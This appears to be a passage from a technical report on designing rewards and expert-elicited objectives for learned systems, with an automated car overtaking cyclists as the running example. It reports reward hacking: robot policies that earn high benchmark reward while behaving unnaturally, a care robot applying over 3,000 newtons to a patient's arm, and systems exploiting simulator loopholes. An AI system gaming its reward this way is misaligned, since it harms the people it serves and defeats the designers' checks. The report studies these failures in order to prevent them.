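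A robot can score highly and still behave badly. For *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026), two of the researchers watched simulated robots and rated whether they had completed the task and whether they had done so naturally. Of 67 policies for making a humanoid walk or crawl, nine earned more than 75 per cent of the benchmark's own reward, and the raters judged all nine unnatural. Policies that the researchers scripted to hop backwards or rock on the spot scored about as well. A care robot that learned to scratch a patient's itch also scored well, but at one point it pressed on the patient's arm with more than 3,000 newtons, roughly the weight of 300 kilograms.

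Video alone would not have revealed that force. The raters' judgements of completion correlated with the benchmark score at 0.78 for simple arm tasks such as pressing a button, but at only 0.36 for the care robot and 0.26 for the humanoid. Some camera angles hid the outcome, and an AI judge scored those clips anyway until the researchers noticed. An analyst showing experts video of trained behaviour should display readings of force, speed or distance beside it, and ask the experts whether anything they would normally feel or hear is missing. The two raters agreed less about naturalness (0.54) than about completion (0.83), so the analyst should get a second expert's opinion on complaints about how natural the behaviour looks.

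### Tuning by trial and error

When a trained system doesn't behave as designers want, they usually adjust the reward and train again. In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) found that 22 of the 24 experts they surveyed had designed their latest reward this way. They then gave 30 people with training in reinforcement learning an hour to design a reward for the same hungry and thirsty agent and choose a learning algorithm and its settings.

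Fifty-three per cent of participants submitted a reward whose best policy was wrong in at least one layout of the grid. Most of these rewards worked when food and water were close together and failed when they were far apart, as one would expect if participants had tuned them on easy layouts. The main cause was that 83 per cent of participants scored each situation by how good it seemed, and few considered how the scores would add up. One participant gave 0.3 points for each step spent hungry but not thirsty, so the best policy was to stand at the water and drink forever. Comparing whole runs avoids this mistake because nobody has to score individual moments.

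Trial and error also ties a reward to the algorithm the designer used. Booth and colleagues call a reward *overfit* if it performs better than an alternative with the algorithm used for tuning but worse across a wider range of algorithms. Of the 22 participants they could assess, 15 had discarded a reward that performed much better than their final choice with at least one of three standard algorithms. In a separate experiment, they ranked 5,196 rewards by how well agents trained on them performed. When they changed one setting of the learning algorithm, the new ranking was almost unrelated to the old one, with correlations between 0.04 and 0.12. They tested only one small task with a fixed training time, so the effect may be weaker elsewhere.

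Language models now do much of this tuning. They write a reward as computer code, read the training results and revise the code. In one round that *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* describes, a model wrote eight rewards for pressing a button, and their success rates ranged from 0 to 89 per cent. Further rounds helped less and less in the six methods the researchers compared, probably because most of the rewards were weighted sums and later revisions mainly changed the weights. Automation makes the search easier, but somebody still has to supply the score used to choose the best reward.

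An elicited utility function can be that score. Designers may then tune the training reward freely, as the engineers of ACAS X tuned their penalties, as long as they judge each result by the utility function and change that function only when an expert's answers justify it. Knox and colleagues likewise accept changes to an objective after training only if watching the system has taught the designer something about what counts as good performance.

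### Optimising, asking again and optimising

A workable loop has five steps.

1. *Hold back comparisons.* Before fitting any weights, the analyst sets aside about a quarter of the expert's comparisons as a test set. Passes on the same stretch of road should all go into the same group, or the test will be too easy. The test pairs should come from a random draw, because rules that select informative questions favour close calls. A few pairs with grave outcomes and obvious answers belong in the test set too.
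2. *Fit and check.* The analyst fits the weights, runs the checks on paper and calculates the coefficient on the test set.
3. *Train and show.* The expert watches some random runs, the highest-scoring runs, and the runs least like anything she has compared before. Unlabelled runs by human drivers and by the previous version make it harder for her to guess what the analyst hopes to hear. Asking whether she trusts the car is a weaker test, since in the trials with medics agreement explained little of the variation in trust.
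4. *Find the cause of each objection.* The analyst asks what the car should have done and scores both versions. If her version scores higher, the objective was right and the training failed, so the weights should stay as they are. If the run she dislikes scores higher, the objective has a loophole.
5. *Repair and repeat.* A loophole calls for new comparisons in that situation, or a new measure. Any test comparison that influenced the repair moves to the fitting set, and fresh ones that include the new behaviour replace it.

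It is important to replace used test comparisons, because choosing the objective that scores best on them can overstate its accuracy. Suppose ten candidate objectives each predict 80 per cent of an expert's answers, and their mistakes are unrelated. On a test set of 40 comparisons, the best of the ten will typically score close to 90 per cent by luck.

The analyst should write down the rules for stopping before the first round. If an expert answers wrongly 10 per cent of the time, any objective can agree with her answers only about 90 per cent of the time, so there is no point in refining the weights beyond that. With 40 test comparisons, a score of 90 per cent is uncertain by about plus or minus 9 points. The analyst should also ask the expert to compare the new system with the last one. If she had no real preference, she would choose the new one in 15 or more of 20 pairs only about 2 per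 cent of the time. If she is evenly split, another round of the same kind will probably add little. If two rounds of new weights have failed to remove an objection, the analyst should look for a missing measure.

Serious faults need a stricter rule, because an expert can watch only a limited number of runs. If she sees 60 random runs without a serious fault, the true rate could still be as high as 5 per cent. The analyst would need about 300,000 passes without a collision to show with the same confidence that the car hits a cyclist in fewer than one pass in 100,000. Only a simulator or a large fleet can provide that many.

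## How elicited objectives compare with engineering specifications

Engineers have traditionally defined good behaviour through specifications made up of requirements, such as fewer than one collision in 100,000 passes. A system that fails this requirement cannot make up for it by saving time. An elicited utility function, by contrast, lets a gain on one measure offset a loss on another.

### The same passes judged both ways

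Suppose engineers require a gap of at least 150 centimetres on every pass, as Spanish law does, and compare three policies over 200 passes. The analyst builds the utility function from the driver's swing weights and value curve. Between 120 and 150 centimetres, she would wait one more second for each extra centimetre. Below 80 centimetres, where she answered no questions, the analyst extends the curve at its steepest slope, two seconds per centimetre.

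| Policy | Gap | Average wait | Total cost, in seconds of waiting | Meets the requirement? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patient | 150 cm every time | 20 seconds | 4,000 | Yes |
| Brisk | 145 cm once, otherwise 150 cm | 12 seconds | 2,405 | No |
| Reckless | 20 cm once, otherwise 150 cm | 10 seconds | 2,210 | No |

The brisk policy fails by 5 centimetres on a single pass, although it saves nearly 27 minutes over the 200 passes. The utility function ranks it above the patient policy, and most cyclists would probably not mind it. But the same function ranks the reckless policy first, because the extra time saved outweighs one near-collision. The analyst could put the brisk policy ahead by raising the near-collision penalty from 210 seconds to more than 405, but the time saved by some other policy could still outweigh the new penalty.

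The requirement treats a gap of 145 centimetres and a gap of 20 centimetres as the same failure, and a car that never overtakes meets it. Engineers could also require the car to wait no more than 60 seconds before overtaking. On a winding road, though, the car may be unable to meet both requirements, and a plain list doesn't indicate which one to break.

| | Specification | Elicited utility function |
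|---|---|---|
| What it expresses | Pass or fail on each requirement | Degrees and trade-offs |
| Authority | Law, standards and contracts | Experts' competence, plus approval by an accountable body |
| Verification | A test or proof for each requirement | Agreement with expert judgements that the analyst held back |
| Tracing | From a requirement to a law or hazard | From a weight to an expert's answers |
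| Unforeseen situations | No answer, or contradictory ones | Always a score, which may be wrong |
| Responsibility for errors | The author for the requirement, the developer for meeting it | The body that approved the trade-offs, the developer for the system's behaviour |

### Authority and responsibility

An expert's skill does not entitle her to trade away other people's safety or to permit breaking the law. The brisk policy would break Spanish law once in 200 passes even if every driver and cyclist preferred it. A manufacturer that wants to use the policy needs the regulator to accept a small rate of violations, and elicited judgements can only support that request.

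Under the law, fault may matter as well as harm. *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks* (Censi, Slutsky and colleagues, 2019) describes an experiment at the self-driving car company nuTonomy. The researchers gave a test car's planner false data indicating that two vehicles had appeared about 12 metres ahead, one in each lane, too close for the car to stop. When the planner treated all collisions alike, the car swerved into the opposite lane and hit the vehicle there, because the longer path gave it more room to brake. When the planner prioritised avoiding collisions for which the car would be at fault, the car stayed in its lane and collided at a higher speed with the vehicle coming the wrong way.

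A driver who compared only the two impacts would probably prefer the slower one, while an insurer might prefer the other. Censi and colleagues conclude that regulators, not engineers, should set priorities like these, after public discussion. Their conclusion also applies to an analyst who chooses how much weight to give fault.

With a specification, investigators can ask separately whether the requirement was right and whether the system met it. They can ask similar questions about an elicited objective only if someone kept a record of who gave each judgement, who fitted the weights and who approved the resulting behaviour. An expert who gave honest judgements should not be held responsible for a crash caused by carelessly fitted weights. Legal liability depends on the country's law in either case.

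### Verification and tracing

An engineer can check a clearance requirement with a distance sensor, but checking a utility function requires further expert judgements, which contain mistakes. This is an advantage of specifications, but only for outcomes that engineers can define precisely. Ellis and colleagues consider the difficulty of turning qualitative assessments into numbers an obstacle to adopting learning-enabled systems.

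In conventional software, engineers break each requirement into smaller ones until they can match every one to a piece of code. In its guidance, the Safety Critical Systems Club (2022), a professional network for safety engineers, points out that learned algorithms lack this link between requirements and code. An engineer can trace the 150-centimetre requirement back to the law, but not forward to the part of a neural network that keeps the car at that distance. Similarly, an analyst can trace an elicited weight back to the expert's answers, but not forward into the network. If a network learned the objective from judgements without named criteria, the analyst can't trace the objective back either.

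The finished system is hard to verify whether its goals come from elicited objectives or engineering specifications. Sparrow and colleagues argue that measuring mission success and testing the system from outside cannot establish that its decisions are dependable. There are too many possible situations to test, and nobody knows how often each will occur, so a random sample may not represent them. Testers therefore need to determine whether a failure came from what the machine perceived, how it reasoned or which action it selected.

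*Trustworthy Autonomy* (Porter, McAnally and colleagues, 2020) recommends treating systems that are hard to certify like medical residents. The owner first puts the least risky capability into supervised use. Meanwhile, the system records what it would have done with riskier capabilities, and it gains more freedom as it demonstrates competence. Experts could compare those recorded decisions with the human operator's actions, which would add data from real conditions without endangering anyone.

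### Situations nobody foresaw

A requirement is valid only in the context its writers assumed. *Setting AI in context* (Heyn, Subbiah and colleagues, 2022) reports interviews with 13 people who work on automated driving, mostly at suppliers and car manufacturers. The study found that companies often failed to document their assumptions about where a system would operate, and that the people who develop its functions were too little involved in defining that context. If nobody has recorded that a 150-centimetre clearance rule assumes dry roads, an engineer may apply it in conditions that require more clearance.

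Even familiar rules can conflict. *Risk-Aware Rulebooks for Multi-Objective Trajectory Evaluation under Uncertainty* (Wongpiromsarn, 2026) gives the example of a motorway with a limit of 65 mph where most people drive at 80. Keeping to the limit and keeping up with traffic may both increase the risk of an accident. *ScenicRules* (Chang, Beyazit and colleagues, 2026) describes a Waymo car that came upon a scooter rider who had fallen into the road. The car could not both stay in its lane and avoid the rider, so it swerved into the next lane and nearly crossed into oncoming traffic.

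A utility function can rank the options in such cases, which is one reason the developers of ACAS X replaced the hand-written rules of TCAS with penalties. But the ranking may depend on a curve that the analyst extended far beyond anything the expert considered, as with the 20-centimetre gap.

### Maximising utility within a limit

Engineers can combine the two forms by maximising the elicited utility function while limiting how often the system may break a requirement:

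maximise E[G(τ)] subject to P(gap < 150 cm) ≤ δ

The experts' answers determine G, and the accountable body chooses δ, the highest acceptable probability of a violation. If δ is 0, only the patient policy qualifies. The other two policies break the requirement on 0.5 per cent of passes, so if δ is 0.01, all three qualify and the reckless policy ranks first. The weakness of this limit is that it restricts how often violations occur, regardless of how serious they are.

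Limiting the size of the shortfall can solve this. Wongpiromsarn describes several measures of risk, including two that are common in finance. *Value at risk* at the 99 per cent level is the smallest shortfall that at least 99 per cent of passes do not exceed. It is zero for all three policies, so a limit on it would not exclude any of them. *Conditional value at risk* is the average shortfall in the worst 1 per cent of passes. The worst two of 200 passes average 2.5 centimetres for the brisk policy and 65 for the reckless one. A limit of 5 centimetres on this average excludes the reckless policy, and the utility function then selects the brisk one.

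An optimiser will also use its allowed violations wherever they save the most time. For overtaking, this may be on narrow, busy roads, where a close pass is especially frightening. Separate limits for different types of road would prevent the car from concentrating its violations there.

It can be hard to judge whether a limit is sensible, but the mathematics offers some help. If the policy may choose at random between behaviours, the best policy under the limit also maximises

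E[G(τ)] − λ P(gap < 150 cm)

for some number λ of zero or more. This λ is the price that the limit places on a violation, and the analyst can convert it into seconds of waiting. If a limit makes a 5-centimetre violation as costly as three hours of waiting, the experts may want a looser limit or a requirement that distinguishes small violations from large ones.

### Scoring how far a run meets a requirement

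*Signal temporal logic* is a formal language for requirements about quantities that change over time. If d(t) is the distance to the cyclist at time t, engineers can write the clearance requirement for a pass lasting T seconds as

always, for t from 0 to T: d(t) ≥ 150 cm

The *robustness* score measures how comfortably a run meets the requirement, or how badly it fails:

ρ = minimum over t of [d(t) − 150]

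A pass that leaves 200 centimetres scores 50, one that leaves 145 scores −5, and one that leaves 20 scores −130. The score for a requirement that something eventually happen uses the maximum over time. A requirement that joins two conditions with "and" takes the lower of their scores.

That last rule causes trouble when the conditions use different units. Suppose the car must leave a gap of at least 150 centimetres and wait no more than 60 seconds. One pass leaves 140 centimetres after a 10-second wait and scores −10. Another leaves 200 centimetres after a 66-second wait and scores −6, so it ranks higher. If the engineer measures the gap in metres, the first pass scores −0.1 and ranks higher instead. Engineers therefore have to rescale the conditions, and choosing the scales amounts to choosing weights. Wongpiromsarn similarly objects that combining all requirements into one formula does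 not capture their unequal importance.

The standard score can also stop changing as a violation gets worse. Chang and colleagues formalised 19 driving rules and gave each a violation score. The score for staying in the drivable area is based partly on how much of the car is outside it. Once the whole car has left the road, that amount stays the same however far the car goes, so they added a term for distance.

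A formal specification can score a car's clearance from other vehicles by the largest shortfall or by the sum of the shortfalls over time. Suppose one car is 10 centimetres too close at one instant, and another is 3 centimetres too close at five instants. The first has the larger maximum, but the second has the larger sum (15 against 10). The formal language can't determine which car behaved worse. An analyst can ask experts to compare the two cars' behaviour, so elicitation is useful even when the result will be a specification.

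### Ranking rules by priority

A *rulebook* keeps its rules separate and ranks them instead of weighting them. Censi and colleagues define a rule as a function r(x) that measures how badly a run x violates some standard, with 0 for full compliance. If every violation of a 45 km/h speed limit scored 1, a car that had exceeded the limit could not improve its score by slowing down, so they suggest counting the time spent above the limit. For a collision with a person, they suggest measuring the kinetic energy transferred to the body, so that a car that cannot avoid the collision at least brakes.

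The ranking of rules then determines a ranking of runs. Run x is at least as good as run y if, for every rule r that x violates more,

r(x) > r(y), there is a higher-priority rule r′ with r′(x) < r′(y)

In other words, only an improvement on a more important rule can excuse doing worse on a less important one.

In another nuTonomy experiment, a car had to pass a stationary vehicle. It crossed the lane boundary to leave enough room when clearance ranked above lane keeping, but stayed in its lane and passed too close when the order was reversed. The specialists in automated vehicles who considered the double yellow line had cited safety, comfort and traffic flow without ranking them. To write a rulebook, they would have had to rank these goals or explicitly leave the ranking open.

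A rulebook can be a *partial order*, which is a ranking that leaves some pairs unranked. For example, *Auditable and Deployable Multi-Agent Motion Planning via Posetal Games from Legal Guidelines* (2026) puts collision avoidance above two other objectives but does not rank those two against each other. This is useful when a regulator wants to fix only the most important priorities. The car still has to act, so the developers must decide whatever the regulator leaves open. At nuTonomy, the developers resolved the remaining ambiguities until they had a complete order.

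Rules of equal rank do not provide trade-offs by themselves either. Under the definition above, if one run does better on the first of two equal rules and another does better on the second, neither run is at least as good as the other. To compare them, the engineer must merge the rules into one, for example by adding them with weights, which Censi and colleagues allow. *Risk-Aware Optimal Control with Rulebooks* (2026) and Wongpiromsarn both describe weighted sums as the case in which all rules have equal rank, but the definition above requires this merging step first. Swing weighting or comparison queries can supply the weights.

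The main weakness of strict priority is that it permits no exchange at all. If clearance ranks above waiting, the patient policy beats the brisk one however much time the brisk one saves. Wongpiromsarn deals with this by replacing each rule with a version that ignores small risks:

r_risk = max(ρ − γ, 0)

Here ρ is a measure of the risk of violating the rule, such as conditional value at risk, and γ is an acceptable level. With γ at 5 centimetres, the clearance scores are 0 for the patient and brisk policies and 60 for the reckless one. The first two tie, so they are ranked by waiting time, which puts the brisk policy first. Unlike a hard limit, this rule still ranks the options when none is acceptable, and the one that exceeds γ by the least comes first.

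The threshold γ creates a sharp step in the ranking. A policy with a risk of 5.1 centimetres would rank below the patient policy even if it saved an hour. A policy with a risk of 4.9 centimetres would not rank higher if it became safer. Experts can help choose γ, but they should see policies on both sides of it before agreeing to a value.

A fixed ranking can also be wrong in some circumstances. Chang and colleagues describe a Tesla that entered the oncoming lane to avoid a large puddle, putting passenger comfort above staying on the correct side of the road. That may be reasonable on an empty road and dangerous on a busy one. A rulebook can handle the difference with context-specific rules, but their number grows quickly. In 2019 nuTonomy's cars used about 15 rules. Censi and colleagues estimated that full coverage of Massachusetts or Singapore, including a rule against scaring farm animals,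 would take about 200.

### Requirements derived from human performance

Engineers can also derive a requirement by measuring what people can do. *If a Human Can See It, So Should Your System* (Hu, Salay and colleagues, 2022) does this for software that recognises cars in images. The principle is that a change to an image should not affect the software if it would not affect a person.

About 2,000 online workers saw images for a fifth of a second each and decided whether they contained a car. The researchers had altered many of the images in one of eight ways, such as adding frost, blur or noise. They measured each alteration on a scale from 0, meaning no harmful visible change, towards 1, and found the level at which people's accuracy fell significantly, which was 0.84 for frost. The software must then be at least as accurate on images with frost up to that level as on the originals. A second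 requirement, with its own threshold, is that the software should give the same answer for an altered image as for the original, whether or not that answer is correct.

None of the 13 models tested met the requirements with 95 per cent confidence. The six models for the larger images fell short on accuracy by at most about half a percentage point. Some of the seven models for small, blurry images fell short by several points, and the worst fell short by eight.

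The test is stricter for the software than for people. Hu and colleagues assumed people were unaffected unless the data showed a significant drop in performance, but they required 95 per cent confidence that a model's performance had not dropped at all. The threshold also depends on the size of the experiment, because smaller drops would be detectable with more participants. It applies only to similar images, and for the small, blurry ones the frost threshold was 0.61.

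This is good evidence that engineers can turn human performance into a requirement that a computer can check, but weak evidence about expert objectives, because the participants were not experts and were recognising cars rather than judging behaviour. An analyst could adapt the method by showing experienced drivers passes with different gaps and finding the gap at which their approval starts to fall. The resulting requirement would describe what drivers accept, and cyclists might need a stricter one.

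### How well specified metrics match human judgement

There is little direct evidence. Chang and colleagues compared their rulebook with a public dataset in which annotators had chosen between pairs of driving trajectories. The rulebook's rankings differed from the annotators' choices on about 20 per cent of pairs. Some of that difference probably comes from the annotators' mistakes. If they answered wrongly 10 per cent of the time, independently of the rulebook's errors, the rulebook would have been wrong on about one pair in eight.

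This is a respectable result for a hand-written ranking, but agreement with annotators does not show that expert drivers would agree. Like the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient, a count of pairs does not distinguish trivial disagreements from those that involve a crash.

Agreement also seems to depend heavily on the task. For the simulated robots, benchmark scores matched people's judgements far better on simple arm tasks than for a humanoid. Those benchmarks were not full engineering specifications, so the comparison mainly shows that a precise score can leave out things people notice.

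A better study would collect experts' judgements of a set of runs, score the same runs with both a specification and an elicited utility function, and test which better predicts further judgements. It would also train a system on each and have different experts compare the results without knowing which was which. Without such studies, the case for either rests mostly on reasoning and worked examples.

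### What assurance guidance asks for

Safety engineers use *assurance* to mean using arguments and evidence to show that a system is safe enough to use. The Safety Critical Systems Club's guidance, SCSC-153B, lists "objectives" for this work. These are goals for the safety team, not performance objectives for a machine, but several are relevant to elicitation.

One guidance document asks developers to define acceptably safe behaviour for the whole system. It recommends considering outcomes, such as a vehicle stopping too late, before component actions, such as applying the brakes too late. It also recommends treating unsafe events as losses to at least one stakeholder. Both recommendations fit well with asking experts why each stated aim matters until they reach fundamental objectives.

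Another asks developers to measure an algorithm's performance objectively, in a way that follows from the system's requirements. For reinforcement learning, the reward function should encourage the desired behaviour without leaving loopholes. Loopholes are a particular concern in simulators, where a system can learn to exploit flaws that don't exist in the real world. The guidance suggests training in one simulator and evaluating in another, though building two is expensive. According to the guidance, users have not yet proven the objectives in practice.

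Three other documents approach the problem from different directions:

- AMLAS, a method from the University of York, starts from the safety requirements of the whole system and derives requirements for the learned component. It was designed for supervised learning, in which a model learns from labelled examples, so it doesn't directly cover reward functions.
- UL 4600, a standard for autonomous products, asks for a *safety case*, a structured argument backed by evidence.
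- ISO 21448, a standard for road vehicles, covers hazards that arise although nothing has broken, as when low sun hides a pedestrian from a camera. It asks developers to set criteria for acceptable risk.

All three concern safety, so they largely leave trade-offs such as comfort against time to the developer. An elicitation can still contribute to a safety case. The analyst should keep the list of fundamental objectives, the experts' answers, the range of situations those answers covered, the results on held-back comparisons, and every objection experts raised after training. An assessor can then see which claims are supported by tests and which rely on judgement.

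### Agreeing on performance indicators

Engineers on the same project may also disagree about what to measure. In *Coordinating Stakeholders in the Consideration of Performance Indicators and Respective Interface Requirements*, Schubert, Loba and colleagues (2026) describe a process they used in a German project that involved about 40 institutions and built automated vehicles. The paper's *performance indicators* are quantities that a vehicle monitors about itself while driving so that it can adapt when something goes wrong.

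Safety engineers work downwards from hazards. For a pedestrian on a crossing, they might want to monitor the probability that the car fails to detect the person. The car can't measure this directly, so *function experts*, the engineers who know each component, propose proxies such as the uncertainty of the vision software, the weather or the time of day. Function experts also work upwards from known failures, and might add the camera's temperature or a signal that a plastic bag has covered the lens.

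A coordinator collects the proposals in a shared log, which records each indicator's meaning, unit, possible range and, ideally, uncertainty. The coordinator then merges duplicates, and system engineers check whether the vehicle can supply each indicator. If it can't supply one, the group has to find a substitute or do without the information.

Schubert and colleagues report that clear roles and joint workshops helped. Function experts had often seen requests for information as an extra burden, but they were more willing to provide it when told why others needed it. However, the project's documentation tool could not formally link each decision to the requirement behind it, so the group did not achieve full traceability. The evidence comes from the team that developed the process, and there was no comparison group.

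An analyst could keep a similar log for elicited measures, adding columns for the fundamental objective, the expert who proposed the measure and the range that the questions covered. The log would also show where a proxy for safety has replaced the outcome experts care about.

The process leaves out the thresholds at which an indicator should trigger a response. Engineers can measure how often the car fails to detect pedestrians in heavy rain. Experienced drivers can help judge how much delay is worth accepting to reduce that rate by comparing a car that slows down early with one that keeps going longer.
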